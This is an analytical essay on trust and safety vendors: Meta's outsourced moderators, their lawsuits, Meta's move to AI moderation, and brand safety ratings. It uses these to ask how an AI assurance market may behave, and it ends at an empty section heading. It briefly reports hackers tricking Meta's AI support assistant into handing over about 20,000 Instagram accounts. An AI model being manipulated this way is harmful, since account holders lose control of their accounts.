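# What the trust and safety vendor industry suggests about a future AI assurance market

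## What these vendors sell, and who pays them

Trust and safety is the work of finding and limiting abuse, fraud and harmful content on online services. It includes deleting terrorist videos, closing scammers' accounts, checking users' ages and writing the rules for these decisions. Social networks, marketplaces, dating apps and games companies employ their own staff for this, but since the 2000s they have also bought much of it from vendors, outside firms that do the work, measure it or vouch for it. Advertisers and online shops buy related services, such as checks on whether real people saw an advertisement or whether the person placing an order owns the card.

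AI companies are also starting to buy two kinds of outside checks. An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. AI assurance is a judgement by a party other than the maker, for others to rely on, that a system or company meets stated criteria. The assurer signs an opinion, which may draw on evaluations, internal documents, staff interviews and security logs. A developer can evaluate its own model but cannot assure it in this sense. The trade uses "assurance" more loosely. *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026), by PwC, a consultancy with a stake in the matter, lists "AI governance and assurance" among the things suppliers should offer, but mostly uses the phrase to mean tracing and documenting automated decisions.

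Several large AI developers have now promised the White House they will hire outside auditors, so a market for AI assurance is forming with very little history. Does the record of trust and safety vendors, which goes back about twenty years, show how firms that sell AI assurance will behave?

### Four services under one name

People in the industry use "vendor" for companies in quite different lines of business, and the differences matter most when something goes wrong.

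| Service | What the vendor delivers | Who pays | Whom the vendor checks | Who relies on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation (doing the work) | Decisions on posts and accounts | The platform | The platform's users | The platform and its users |
| Verification (measuring) | Counts and ratings, such as the share of ad views that came from bots | Mostly the advertiser | Websites and platforms that sell ad space | The advertiser |
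| Assurance (vouching) | A signed opinion | Usually the company under examination | That same company | Regulators, customers, the public |
| Guarantee (bearing the loss) | A verdict, and repayment if it proves wrong | The shop | The shop's customers | The shop |

Moderation is mainly a labour business. TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing company, had about 65,500 staff in 13 countries at the end of 2025. Trust and safety, which at TaskUs includes checks for financial crime, brought in roughly $308 million that year, or 26% of its service revenue. Its moderators apply the client's policies. According to PwC, contracts for such work have usually been time-and-materials, meaning the client pays for hours and costs. Unless the client checks the work, the vendor earns the same whether its decisions are right or wrong. TaskUs warns investors that losing a key client could hurt it, and this dependence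 gives a large buyer of moderation labour, such as Meta, strong bargaining power.

In ad verification, the buyer and the company being checked are different, which looks like a cleaner arrangement. DoubleVerify is one of the largest firms. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, it checks whether a real person could have seen each ad, whether the ad was in view, whether it appeared in the intended country and whether the content beside it suited the brand. The advertiser pays a fee per ad. DoubleVerify measured 9.5 trillion ads and similar transactions in 2025 on revenue of $748 million, or about eight cents per thousand.

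DoubleVerify has potential conflicts of interest. It also sells software and data to the publishers and ad exchanges whose ad space it rates. It needs the big platforms to let its technology in, and it describes many of them as very selective about that. It also sells a tool that helps advertisers choose which ads to buy, so it can end up grading purchases that its own software helped choose.

In assurance, the company being assessed pays for the assessment. The main example in this field is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on how platforms handle illegal and harmful content. It requires the largest platforms to commission and pay for a yearly audit of their compliance. Regulators and users rely on the auditor's opinion, but they don't hire the auditor and can't dismiss it.

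A vendor can also sell a guarantee, which puts its own money behind its verdict. Riskified, an Israeli company, reviews orders for online shops and charges a percentage of the value of each order it approves. If an approved order proves fraudulent, the cardholder's bank takes the payment back from the shop (a chargeback) and Riskified repays the shop, typically as credit on later invoices. Riskified reviewed $155.1 billion of orders in 2025. Unusually for a checker, it publishes what some of its mistakes cost it. Repayments have run at 40% to 42% of its billings in each of the past three years.

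The guarantee also creates a distortion, because a vendor left alone would turn away many honest customers. In an invented example, the vendor earns 50 cents on a $200 order and the shop makes $60. The vendor loses $200 if the order is fraudulent, so it breaks even when the chance of fraud is one in 400. A shop deciding for itself would lose the $140 it paid for the goods, so it would accept the order at any chance of fraud below 30%. This difference is presumably why Riskified agrees to guaranteed approval rates in its contracts. Insurance is the general form of the same bargain, since the insurer pays for the loss and so has its own reason to check well.

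### How the trade grew

*Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem* (Shulruff, Wright and Lazarus, 2025) traces the vendors back to the 2000s. It draws on interviews for a history of the field and on Wright's research among vendors; Lazarus works at Meta. Posts were arriving faster, and in more languages, than the largest platforms' own staff could handle, so the platforms turned to business process outsourcers, companies that mainly ran customer call centres. Platforms could outsource work only once someone had turned it into written rules. This work began with spam and pornography, and expanded to include copyright violations and child sexual abuse material by the mid-2000s and terrorism and extremism by the mid-2010s.

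Detection start-ups followed in the mid-2010s. Former employees of the big platforms founded many of them to sell everyone else the kind of automatic classifier that the big platforms had already built. Each client wanted a classifier tuned to its own rules and formats, but few had the budget for one, so most of the start-ups did not stay independent. Platforms or later vendors bought most of those that survived.

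After 2018, and especially after 2021, a different sort of vendor began selling the whole workflow: the tool in which policy staff write rules, the queue that moderators work through, the manager's dashboard, and the report to the regulator. Large language models helped these vendors because the models can apply a rule written in plain words without a new training set for each policy. New online safety laws also helped by requiring platforms to report outcomes and offer appeals. In *The Evolving Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem*, Bernard (2023) describes meeting many of these firms at TrustCon, the field's annual conference, soon after Twitter, Meta, Google and Amazon had made deep cuts. Two leaders of one of them, the French firm Tremau, had worked on developing the DSA, and the firm was advising three of the 17 platforms that the European Commission had designated as very large.

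Founders of tooling companies told Wright that the DSA had not produced the customers many people expected. Smaller platforms wanted to file the right paperwork on time, so they went to consultants and accounting firms. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Ari Waldman, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Is Trust & Safety Dead or Just Evolving*, worry that companies will "replace action with paperwork". Shulruff and colleagues warn that a platform that runs its appeals and regulatory reports on one vendor's software will find it costly to leave. They also note that vendors stand to gain from each new duty that lawmakers place on platforms, which could bias the advice vendors give on regulation.

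The industry's size is uncertain, and most of the people who have estimated it wanted the industry to grow. The consultancy Duco put trust and safety at about $25 billion in 2024, with third parties supplying more than half of the services, according to *A Recent Report Recommends Investing in Trust and Safety* (LegitScript, 2024), a blog post by a monitoring vendor. *Trust & Safety for Investors* (Bernard, 2024) reports that a philanthropic fund with Google and Discord among its backers paid for Duco's study, which argued for investing in vendors and said little about the risks. Duco counted 222 companies, of which only about 62 were software firms with trust and safety as their core product.

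The British figures are firmer, but they include parental controls and school web filters, so they are not a subset of Duco's total. The UK government's *UK Safety Tech Sector* (2026) found 145 firms with £704 million of revenue in 2024, up from £226 million in 2019. Perspective Economics, a consultancy, compiled the report from company accounts, a survey and other data. The estimate of 100,000 outsourced front-line moderators comes from one person whom Bernard met at the 2023 conference.

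For *Technology and Trust and Safety*, a study for the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, Deloitte interviewed trust and safety leaders at 26 companies. Five of the six large platforms (83%) preferred to build their own tools, while 58% of the small companies worked with outside providers. Large companies spent between $100 million and $5 billion on trust and safety, and most of the others spent between $1 million and $5 million. The companies with the most to spend therefore have the least need for a vendor's software. Companies of all sizes most often outsourced moderation.

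Some of these vendors already sell AI testing, so the trust and safety and AI assurance markets share some companies. Revenue from TaskUs's AI services, which include data preparation as well as testing and evaluating clients' language models, rose from about $139 million in 2024 (14% of service revenue) to about $213 million in 2025 (18%). Perspective Economics found some British safety firms moving into safety scores for language models. PwC wants suppliers to offer adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system the way a malicious user would.

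### Services whose quality the buyer cannot see

A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is the textbook case, because a driver whose car runs again still does not know whether it needed the new part. Verification is close to a pure example. An advertiser who reads that bots accounted for 1% of its ad views cannot tell whether the true share was 1% or 10%, and if it could find out cheaply, it would not need the vendor.

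The quality of the other services is harder to judge in some cases than in others. A platform can check moderation decisions by having its own staff review a sample of the same posts, but this costs money and works only where the rules give a clear answer. A shop learns about the fraud its vendor let through when the bank takes the money back, but it never learns which of the refused customers were honest. A wrong audit opinion may go unnoticed for years, because a company with poor controls looks just like one with good controls until something goes wrong.

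Buyers who cannot judge a vendor's accuracy choose based on price, speed, name recognition, and how little trouble its reports cause. Careful checking costs more, and a vendor that does it has trouble proving that its work is worth the extra money. Competition between vendors can therefore lower quality, even though it raises quality in a market like chairs, where buyers can judge the product.

The difficulty gets worse when the company being checked pays the checker, because it may prefer a good report to an accurate one and can choose among checkers. Capture happens when a checker's judgement shifts towards the interests of those it checks, those who pay it or those who hold power over it. This rarely requires a bribe. A checker can define the question narrowly, choose a sample likely to give good results, set a high bar for calling something a failure or use milder words in the summary,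 and it can defend each choice separately. Capture can also happen when the company being checked doesn't pay the checker. Advertisers pay DoubleVerify, for example, but the platforms it measures decide how much it can see.

### When a softer finding pays

Suppose a checker has found something bad and is deciding whether to tone it down. In the simplest model it gains by doing so when

r × V > q × L

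Here r is the added chance that an unfavourable report loses the client, V is the value of that client's future business, q is the chance that a false favourable report is exposed, and L is the checker's loss if it is.

Suppose a client is worth $10 million in future fees, and an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points. Reporting honestly then costs the checker $2 million on average. If outsiders catch one false report in twenty, and being caught costs $20 million, softening the report costs $1 million on average, which leaves the checker $1 million better off. Being caught costs twice as much as losing the client, but it fails to deter the checker because the added chance of losing the client is four times the chance of being caught.

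Changing any one term far enough reverses the result.

| Term | In the example | Softening stops paying | What could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, added chance of losing the client | 20% | below 10% | Somebody else appoints the checker, or the client cannot dismiss it during a fixed term |
| V, value of the client's future business | $10 million | below $5 million | Compulsory rotation; a ban on selling the client other services |
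| q, chance of exposure | 5% | above 10% | A second checker repeats a sample of the work; testers slip in cases whose correct answer they already know; whistleblowers have protection |
| L, loss on exposure | $20 million | above $40 million | Legal liability, loss of accreditation, a guarantee |

A firm cannot lose more than it has, so raising the penalty does little to deter a small checker with few assets, which would go bankrupt long before paying $40 million. Raising q has no such limit short of certainty. Riskified's q is high because when it approves a fraudulent order that it has guaranteed, the chargeback usually exposes the mistake. Its L is the price of the order, so it has almost nothing to gain by approving an order it believes to be bad.

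The sign of r can also change. A vendor that sells protection against bots may keep its clients by finding many bots, which would tempt it to exaggerate. The model also leaves out honest error. Much bad checking probably comes from haste, limited access or not knowing what to look for, and a bigger penalty alone fixes none of these. Finally, the model treats the checker as one person. In a real firm, a manager whose bonus depends on keeping a client this year feels V almost at once, while L may fall on colleagues or shareholders long after that manager has left.

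## Outsourced content moderation at Meta

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and it has probably bought more moderation labour than any other company. In 2012 it started hiring outside firms to review posts. By 2021 it had used at least ten, along with a network of subcontractors, according to The Irish Times' *The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The largest was the consultancy Accenture. Global Voices' *Lawsuit against Meta in Kenya paves the way for African countries* (2023) also lists Genpact in India, Cognizant in the United States, Covalen in Ireland and, until early 2023, Sama in Kenya. Majorel, a Luxembourg company, then took over Sama's moderation work. The Canadian firm Telus ran a large site in Barcelona.

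The history of these vendors is relevant to AI assurance, even though they were not auditors, because Meta had so much power over them. Meta wrote the rules, decided which answers were right, kept the contract's terms private and could end it.

### What Facebook bought

By 2021 Accenture's contracts with Facebook were worth at least $500 million a year, and Accenture employed more than a third of the roughly 15,000 people who reviewed Facebook's content. That works out to a price of up to $100,000 a year per moderator, but the true price was lower because the money also paid for other services. These included looking for fake accounts and keeping abuse off celebrities' pages, according to a passage of the investigation reposted in Everest Group's *The Silent Partner Cleaning up Facebook for $500 Million a Year*.

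Since moderation vendors usually bill by the hour, Facebook set accuracy targets to get good decisions. The target for Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, which had 800 moderators, was 98%. The site regularly missed it, according to the local paper Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's summary of an investigation by the Verge, a technology news site. Individual moderators had scores too. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton 2019), the Verge's first investigation of Cognizant, describes a moderator who started with 100 points and risked dismissal if their score fell below 95.

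Missing a target had more visible consequences for the moderators than for Cognizant. Supervisors in Tampa pressed staff to do better, and moderators elsewhere lost their jobs. Some of the dismissed moderators threatened to return and hurt former colleagues, and one employee began carrying a concealed gun to work. Facebook kept using Cognizant until Cognizant itself decided to leave.

Outsiders could see little of this. Moderators signed non-disclosure agreements, and Accenture and Facebook rarely acknowledged working together, according to Benton Institute's *The Silent Partner Cleaning Up Facebook for $500 Million a Year*. Academics had no way to find out whether Genpact's moderators were more accurate than Accenture's. Other platforms could not easily compare the vendors either, and a vendor's having a famous client may have mattered more to them than any accuracy score. Accenture's executives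 said they had used the Facebook work to win contracts from YouTube, Twitter and Pinterest.

Most of what the public learned came from moderators who talked to reporters anyway, and their accounts had some effect on the vendors. News coverage had linked Accenture to the work, and some of its moderators reported depression, anxiety and paranoia. According to The New York Times' *How Facebook Relies on Accenture to Scrub Toxic Content* (2021), Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, ordered a review of the ethical, legal and reputational risks, but the company kept the business.

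### Scoring by agreement

Auditors scored moderators by re-checking a sample of the posts they had reviewed, using the same Facebook policy. A moderator's decision counted as correct if the auditor agreed with it. A Cognizant employee told the Verge, in a passage that Futurism quotes, that "accuracy is only judged by agreement" and called the number "fake." If the moderator and the auditor both left up a post that was obviously selling heroin, the employee said, the decision was scored as correct.

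Even with a perfect auditor, a moderator can get a high score and still miss many violations, because most posts are harmless. Suppose a moderator reviews 1,000 posts, of which 30 break the rules.

| | Moderator removes it | Moderator leaves it up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post breaks the rules | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Post is within the rules | 10 | 960 | 970 |

The moderator and the auditor agree on 980 of the 1,000 posts, so the score is 98%, which is what Facebook wanted from its Tampa site. Yet a third of the violations are still online, and a third of the removals were mistakes. A moderator who removed nothing would score 97%.

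If the auditor misreads the rule in the same way as the moderator and would also have left up those 10 violations, the two disagree only about the 10 wrongful removals. The score rises to 99%, although users see the same posts as before. Mistakes of this kind were likely at Cognizant, where moderators and auditors relied on the same guidance. Employees told the Verge that policies could change several times a day and that updates appeared out of order in a feed resembling Facebook's. The moderator, the auditor or both could be working from an old version of the rules.

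The score was also a noisy measure of individual moderators. If an auditor re-checks 50 posts a week, a moderator whose long-run agreement is 98% will still score below 95% about one week in thirteen by chance. At the violation rate in the table, more than a fifth of such samples would contain no violations, so they could not show whether the moderator can spot one. Real queues contain a higher share of violations, since users or software have already flagged many of the posts in them.

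Two other numbers would fix the arithmetic problem: the share of violations that the moderator removed (67% in the example) and the share of removals that were correct (also 67%). They would not reveal the mistakes that moderators and auditors share. Finding those requires a known-answer test, in which someone mixes in posts whose correct verdict is known. The test's reliability still depends on the judgment of the people who set those verdicts.

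A moderator who wants to keep the job should therefore predict what the auditor will decide. If the moderator is sure that a post is a veiled threat but expects the auditor to read it as a joke, removing the post will probably lower the moderator's score, and leaving it up probably won't. The vendor is in the same position, because its score rises when its staff think like Facebook's staff and falls when they notice something Facebook's staff have missed.

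Facebook had good reason to want its 15,000 contractors to agree rather than each apply their own idea of hate speech. Users would reasonably object if the same photograph stayed up when someone in Phoenix reviewed it and came down when someone in Nairobi did. Facebook also opened sites in Phoenix, Austin and Tampa from 2017 in the hope of making decisions more accurate, according to a passage from Newton's second investigation that Pixel Envy's *Interviews with Contract Moderators for Facebook Describe PTSD* reproduces.

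But agreement only measures how well a vendor applies a rule. The vendor got no credit for pointing out that a rule was bad, or that a product such as live video was spreading violent material faster than anyone could remove it. Its managers could raise these problems privately, at the risk of annoying a very large client. The moderators who saw the posts had signed nondisclosure agreements covering them.

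### Injuries and lawsuits

Cognizant's American moderators earned $15 an hour, or about $28,000 a year, according to Kelleher's (2019) summary of the Verge's findings, *Facebook Content Moderators Take Home Minimum Wage, Anxiety, and Trauma, Report Says*. Former moderators described anxiety and symptoms of trauma that lasted long after they left. Newton found that one moderator was entitled to nine minutes of "wellness time" a day. After the first investigation, Facebook promised to audit its outsourcing partners more rigorously and hold more focus groups with their staff.

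Cognizant left the business eight months later. *Facebook content moderation vendor quits the business after Verge investigations* (Newton, 2019) quotes the company's explanation that some of its content work was "not in line with our strategic vision". Cognizant gave up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and decided to lay off 6,000 people, according to *Why a top content moderation company quit the business* (Newton, 2019). So reporting on the moderators' working conditions ended with thousands of them losing their jobs, while Facebook still had posts to review and other vendors to send them to.

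In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to more than 11,000 moderators in the United States who had sued over harm to their mental health, an average of less than $4,800 each before lawyers' fees. Facebook also agreed to provide counselling, according to *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT, an Australian university. Reviewers can now blur images and remove their colour, but a recent Australian study questioned whether this helps much. AI work may now be causing the same kind of injury. *The Repost* quotes a person who tested safety guardrails for Meta's AI and spent "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile".

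The dispute in Kenya has gone on much longer. Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the suit alleges that misleading job advertisements did not warn applicants what the work involved, and that this amounted to forced labour and, for those brought from elsewhere in Africa, human trafficking. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing". Its late founder, Leila Janah, had defended the company's low pay by saying that paying far more would "distort local labor markets". Newsday reported that some moderators told the Associated Press they had watched horrific material for eight hours a day for $414 a month. That is less than a fifth of what Cognizant paid in the United States.

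A second group sued in March 2023, after losing their jobs when Meta moved the Nairobi work from Sama to Majorel. They allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire them. Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the moderators, describes this as blacklisting. It says that Sama's staff at first believed the jobs no longer existed.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was not based in Kenya and did not directly employ the moderators. The courts have mostly disagreed so far. In June 2023 a judge held that Meta was the "true employer". Foxglove believed this was the first such ruling in the world (*Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation*, 2023). According to the legal blog Conflict of Laws, one of the judge's reasons was that the moderators reviewed content in Facebook's own software. Facebook's control of that software,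 which let it check every vendor in the same way, thus became evidence that it employed the vendors' staff.

Meta has won some of the rulings. In December 2023, another judge found that it was not in contempt of court over moderators' unpaid wages (JURIST, *Kenya judge dismisses contempt of court charges against Meta*, 2023). But Meta lost its appeal on jurisdiction in September 2024. By then the second group was seeking $1.6 billion, and both Meta and Sama were defending their employment practices (ABC News, *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*).

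In April 2026, four years after Motaung sued, the parties were still waiting for a date for a full hearing, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). In a procedural ruling, the court had combined the petitions, which now cover 187 moderators besides Motaung, and ordered Meta director Laura O'Hanlon to face cross-examination. The moderators say her sworn statement wrongly denies that Meta had a part in hiring and dismissing them. Another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, asked for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports the group's complaint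 that workers end up pursuing a contractor while the company that benefits stays out of reach.

### Meta replaces moderators with AI

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would reduce its "reliance on third-party vendors" for enforcing its content rules (Meta, 2026). More advanced AI systems would take over repetitive reviews of graphic material and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. The change would take a few years, and Meta would deploy each system only after it consistently outperformed existing methods. Meta did not name the vendors it would cut, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

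The change went faster than that suggests. In June the Financial Times reported that large language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta wanted the share to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Summaries of the report differ on when Meta reached half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025, before the March announcement, while heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives half as the share in mid-2026.

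People have also misread the 90%, which is a share of review tasks, and only for certain kinds of content. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents it as a share of staff. The two shares could differ a great deal, because the remaining tenth of the tasks may take the longest. The figure also doesn't measure how well the AI decides.

Meta cites its own tests as evidence of quality. Its spokesperson told the Guardian in November that the newer systems make "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, gives the statement at length. These figures are relative, and the statement did not include the underlying error rates. In the example above, the moderator found 20 violations and wrongly removed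 10 posts. An AI system with the advantage Meta reports would find 22 and wrongly remove between eight and nine. Eight of the 30 violations would still be online, and agreement would rise from 98% to 98.3%. This improvement would matter across billions of posts, but it is modest.

The examples Meta chose for its March announcement were more impressive. One system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before, though the share of all scams this represents is unknown. User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. On a broader measure, AI that detects fake sites cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. If both sets of results are right, the AI must be much better than people at some tasks and only slightly better,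 or worse, at others.

Several Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the company's automated moderation systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down legitimate posts, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Some teams had lost about half their people. One employee who tried to raise a problem found that the teams responsible no longer existed. The Financial Times' sources had made similar complaints in June. They also said that Meta had too few metrics to judge the systems' performance, which Meta denied.

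Both accounts could be true. Suppose 80% of human moderators' mistakes occur in English and 20% in other languages, and AI makes a quarter fewer mistakes in English but 35% more in other languages. Total mistakes then fall by 13%, Meta's figure, while a user in Nairobi or Istanbul gets a worse service. Meta has said the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, but they could still make more mistakes than human moderators in some of those languages. Error rates for each language and each rule would do much to settle the question.

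The employees' evidence also has limits. They were anonymous and few, they were watching colleagues lose their jobs, and staff who deal with complaints mostly see the cases that went wrong. The only outside count is by Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier monthly rate, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The increase could reflect worse decisions, but it could also reflect a busier political calendar or more people knowing where to report a takedown. The count also does not separate AI decisions from human ones. Meta said that the same rules apply to everyone, called claims of political bias "baseless" and pointed out that users can appeal.

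The result also depends on who set the right answers in Meta's tests. The models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals. If similar reviewers set the test answers, the 13% is again a measure of agreement, and an AI that had learned the reviewers' shared mistakes would score well by repeating them. The Cognizant employee's complaint would then apply to the software too. Meta may have used a more careful panel of experts, but it has an interest in the result either way, because the Financial Times' sources expect the change to save it billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason for the change.

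Average error rates also leave out deliberate attacks. Alongside its plans for moderation, Meta launched an AI support assistant that can reset passwords. By June, hackers had tricked the assistant into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts, according to Hutchinson. This was a failure of customer support, but scammers and drug dealers have the same reason to find a trick that gets past content review and use it thousands of times.

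### What happened to the vendors

Accenture could survive losing Meta's business, which at $500 million was only about 1% of its revenue in 2021. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists Accenture among the firms that have supplied Meta's moderators, but the reported job losses have been at operations that are smaller or more dependent on Meta.

Covalen, which supplies Meta with moderation and AI training from Dublin, cut about 300 jobs after a consultation that began in November 2025, RTÉ reported. In 2026 it announced that around 700 more were at risk, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks large redundancies. Eurofound links the cuts to Meta's move away from outside suppliers. Covalen said it was supporting the affected teams and following the legally required consultation. Its staff went on strike in January and May. Their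 union blamed the cuts on Meta's spending on AI. It also demanded that Meta drop a six-month "cooling-off" period before staff, including those made redundant, can work for another of its vendors, according to The Journal, an Irish news site.

In Barcelona, Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025 when its contract with Meta ended. The layoffs came before Meta's March announcement, so AI may not explain them. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that more than half of the workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin, and that a minority union has sued both companies, calling the layoffs retaliation. Telus attributed the cuts to the end of the contract, and the larger unions had agreed to the redundancy terms.

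Sama had already lost the Nairobi moderation work but still did other work for Meta. In April 2026 it lost that work too and announced 1,108 redundancies after failing to persuade Meta to stay, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

Neither Meta nor the vendors publicly blamed inaccurate moderation for any of these cuts. A vendor could hit its 98% target every month and still lose its largest client because the client had found a cheaper method, changed its strategy or preferred another supplier. Software suppliers face the same risk. Meta had been using Google's Gemini models for moderation, but by June 2026 it had told its staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

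## Brand safety ratings sold to advertisers

Brand safety means keeping a company's ads away from content it does not want them to appear beside, such as pornography or racist abuse. DoubleVerify and its rival Integral Ad Science (IAS) sell this as a service. Meta could re-check a sample of its moderators' decisions, but advertisers have a harder time checking these two firms. A large campaign reaches more pages than any marketing department could open, and the vendors have often told customers only which websites their ads appeared on, not which pages.

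### How a page gets its rating

When someone opens a web page, the publisher's software auctions the ad slot in a fraction of a second. Advertisers bid through buying platforms such as those of Google, Amazon and The Trade Desk.

Ideally the vendor has rated the page before the auction. DoubleVerify uses software to analyse a page's address, text, images, sound and links, and linguists and other staff help define the topics. It does the same for video. The advertiser chooses from more than 100 categories to avoid, including crime, politics and natural disasters, and the buying platform does not bid on pages in those categories.

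This filter misses some unsuitable pages, and some advertisers don't switch it on, so the vendor can also put code inside the ad. When the ad loads, the code checks the page and can block the ad, though by then the advertiser has usually bought the slot. The code also records where each ad ran, and the vendor uses these records to report what share of impressions (single displays of an ad) were on suitable pages.

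Many pages have no rating. DoubleVerify's *Statement on Adalytics Report* (2025) explains that the firm classifies a page only after it has carried a certain amount of advertising. Customers who buy its more advanced filter can refuse unclassified pages, and most do.

### What seven cents per thousand ads pays for

Like DoubleVerify, IAS charges mainly by volume, typically per thousand impressions, according to Gartner, a research company. DoubleVerify (2026) reported an average 2025 fee of seven cents per thousand ads measured. At that price, DoubleVerify can't afford to have people look at most pages. A minute of a moderator's time at Cognizant's old rate of $15 an hour cost 25 cents, which is DoubleVerify's fee for about 3,600 ads, more than many pages will ever carry.

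The vendor earns the same fee whether its rating is right or wrong, so it earns more by measuring more ads. One advertiser quoted in Digiday's *New Adalytics report raises new questions about use of AI systems* suggested paying for each ad blocked instead, but admitted that this could cause other problems. A vendor paid that way would earn more by blocking ads on harmless pages.

DoubleVerify also needs the cooperation of the companies that sell ads to measure more of them. Ad-buying platforms collect DoubleVerify's fees from advertisers and keep a share. Google and Amazon run such platforms and also sell their own ad space. Social networks can refuse to give a vendor access, which matters more each year because DoubleVerify wants social media, streaming television and AI services to grow from under 30% of its revenue to about half.

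IAS, too, sells tools to the publishers whose pages it rates, and earned $15.7 million from them in the first quarter of 2024. DoubleVerify earned $18.9 million from publishers and ad-selling platforms in the third quarter of 2026, about 9% of its revenue. That is probably too little to make DoubleVerify inflate its rating of any one website. A large platform that could block its access has much more influence over it.

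### The ratings that Adalytics read

Adalytics' *"AI" brand safety technology*, published in August 2024, began when the head of global media at a multinational company asked for a review of its ad placements. Its ad agency, buying platform and verification vendor had all told the company that its campaigns were 100% brand safe. Adalytics, a research firm that also sells services to advertisers, found that some of the ads had run on pages with pornographic titles.

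Adalytics then asked marketers at several large brands to review a collection of pages and say which they would consider unsafe. Most of the pages came from Fandom, which hosts encyclopedias written by fans. Some were vile, but others, such as a Star Trek encyclopedia's entry on decapitation, would have bothered only a cautious advertiser.

Adalytics collected ads that had appeared on these pages, partly from public archives of web crawls, and examined their code. Some of the code contained what looked like billing records. On a page whose title called for the lynching of Black people, ads for IKEA, UPS, Disney and others included a reference to a charge for DoubleVerify's brand safety service. A Grammarly ad with a similar reference to IAS's service ran on a page that repeated a racial slur 5,861 times.

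IAS's own ratings were also visible on websites that used its publisher tool. IAS's server sent the reader's browser a rating for the page in seven categories, whose short codes seem to stand for subjects such as adult content, hate speech and violence. Adalytics compared the ratings of the objectionable pages with those of ordinary news and lifestyle pages.

| Page | IAS's rating |
|---|---|
| Fan page with a racial slur as its title | Very low risk in all seven categories |
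| Fan page titled "Child pornography" | Very low risk in all seven categories |
| Article with a pornographic title | High risk for adult content, medium for offensive content |
| CNN article about a new space capsule | High risk for adult content |
| Reuters article about an antitrust case against Apple | Medium risk for hate speech |
| Article about pumpkin spice lattes | Medium risk for alcohol |
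| Front page of The Washington Post | Medium risk for violence at least once in 10 of 12 months |

Adalytics could not test DoubleVerify in the same way because DoubleVerify does not put its ratings in the page code, as AdExchanger's *Adalytics Report Challenges Verifiers And Pubs That Claim 100% Brand-Safe Media* points out. But DoubleVerify's server did receive the full address of at least one page with an obscene title, and the address contained the obscenity. AdExchanger's reporters opened some of the pages themselves and saw ads for well-known groceries and electronics.

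### Which findings survive the objections

DoubleVerify told Digiday that the results were "entirely manufactured" because the researcher "arbitrarily searched for racist terms". Fandom said the examples came from old sites with very few visitors. Both had a point about frequency, since anyone who searches for slurs on a site with 50 million pages will find some. Adalytics acknowledged that it had used a convenience sample and could not estimate a failure rate, so an advertiser could not tell from the study whether to expect one bad placement in a thousand or one in ten million.

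DoubleVerify also objected that an ad on a bad page does not prove that a filter failed. The advertiser might have put Fandom on a list of approved sites, which overrides the filter, or might have been using DoubleVerify's code only to count views. Adalytics had already raised the possibility of wrong settings in its study, but doubted that they explained everything because it had seen hundreds of brands from several agency groups on such pages. That range of brands makes wrong settings less likely to be the full explanation, but an agency that approves Fandom once may do so for dozens of clients. The study therefore gives advertisers good reason to question DoubleVerify, but does not show that DoubleVerify misjudged any particular page.

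The evidence against IAS is stronger. It rated a page with a racial slur for a title as a very low risk for hate speech, which is wrong however Adalytics found the page and whatever settings the advertisers chose. The ratings came through IAS's publisher tool, though, and advertisers may have received different ones. IAS could have clarified this, but instead it published a statement about its commitment to transparency. According to Digiday's *AI Briefing*, neither firm directly answered questions about how often it visited pages and whether it rated them individually.

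The promise of 100% safety also failed, since a single counterexample disproves it. The vendors' other accuracy claims were hard to use. IAS advertised that it was 42% more accurate than the next best provider, but a customer cannot work out IAS's error rate from that figure. A marketer at a large brand asked Digiday whether 99% accuracy covered the whole web or only the small part the vendor had examined.

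### Ads on a site that hosted child abuse images

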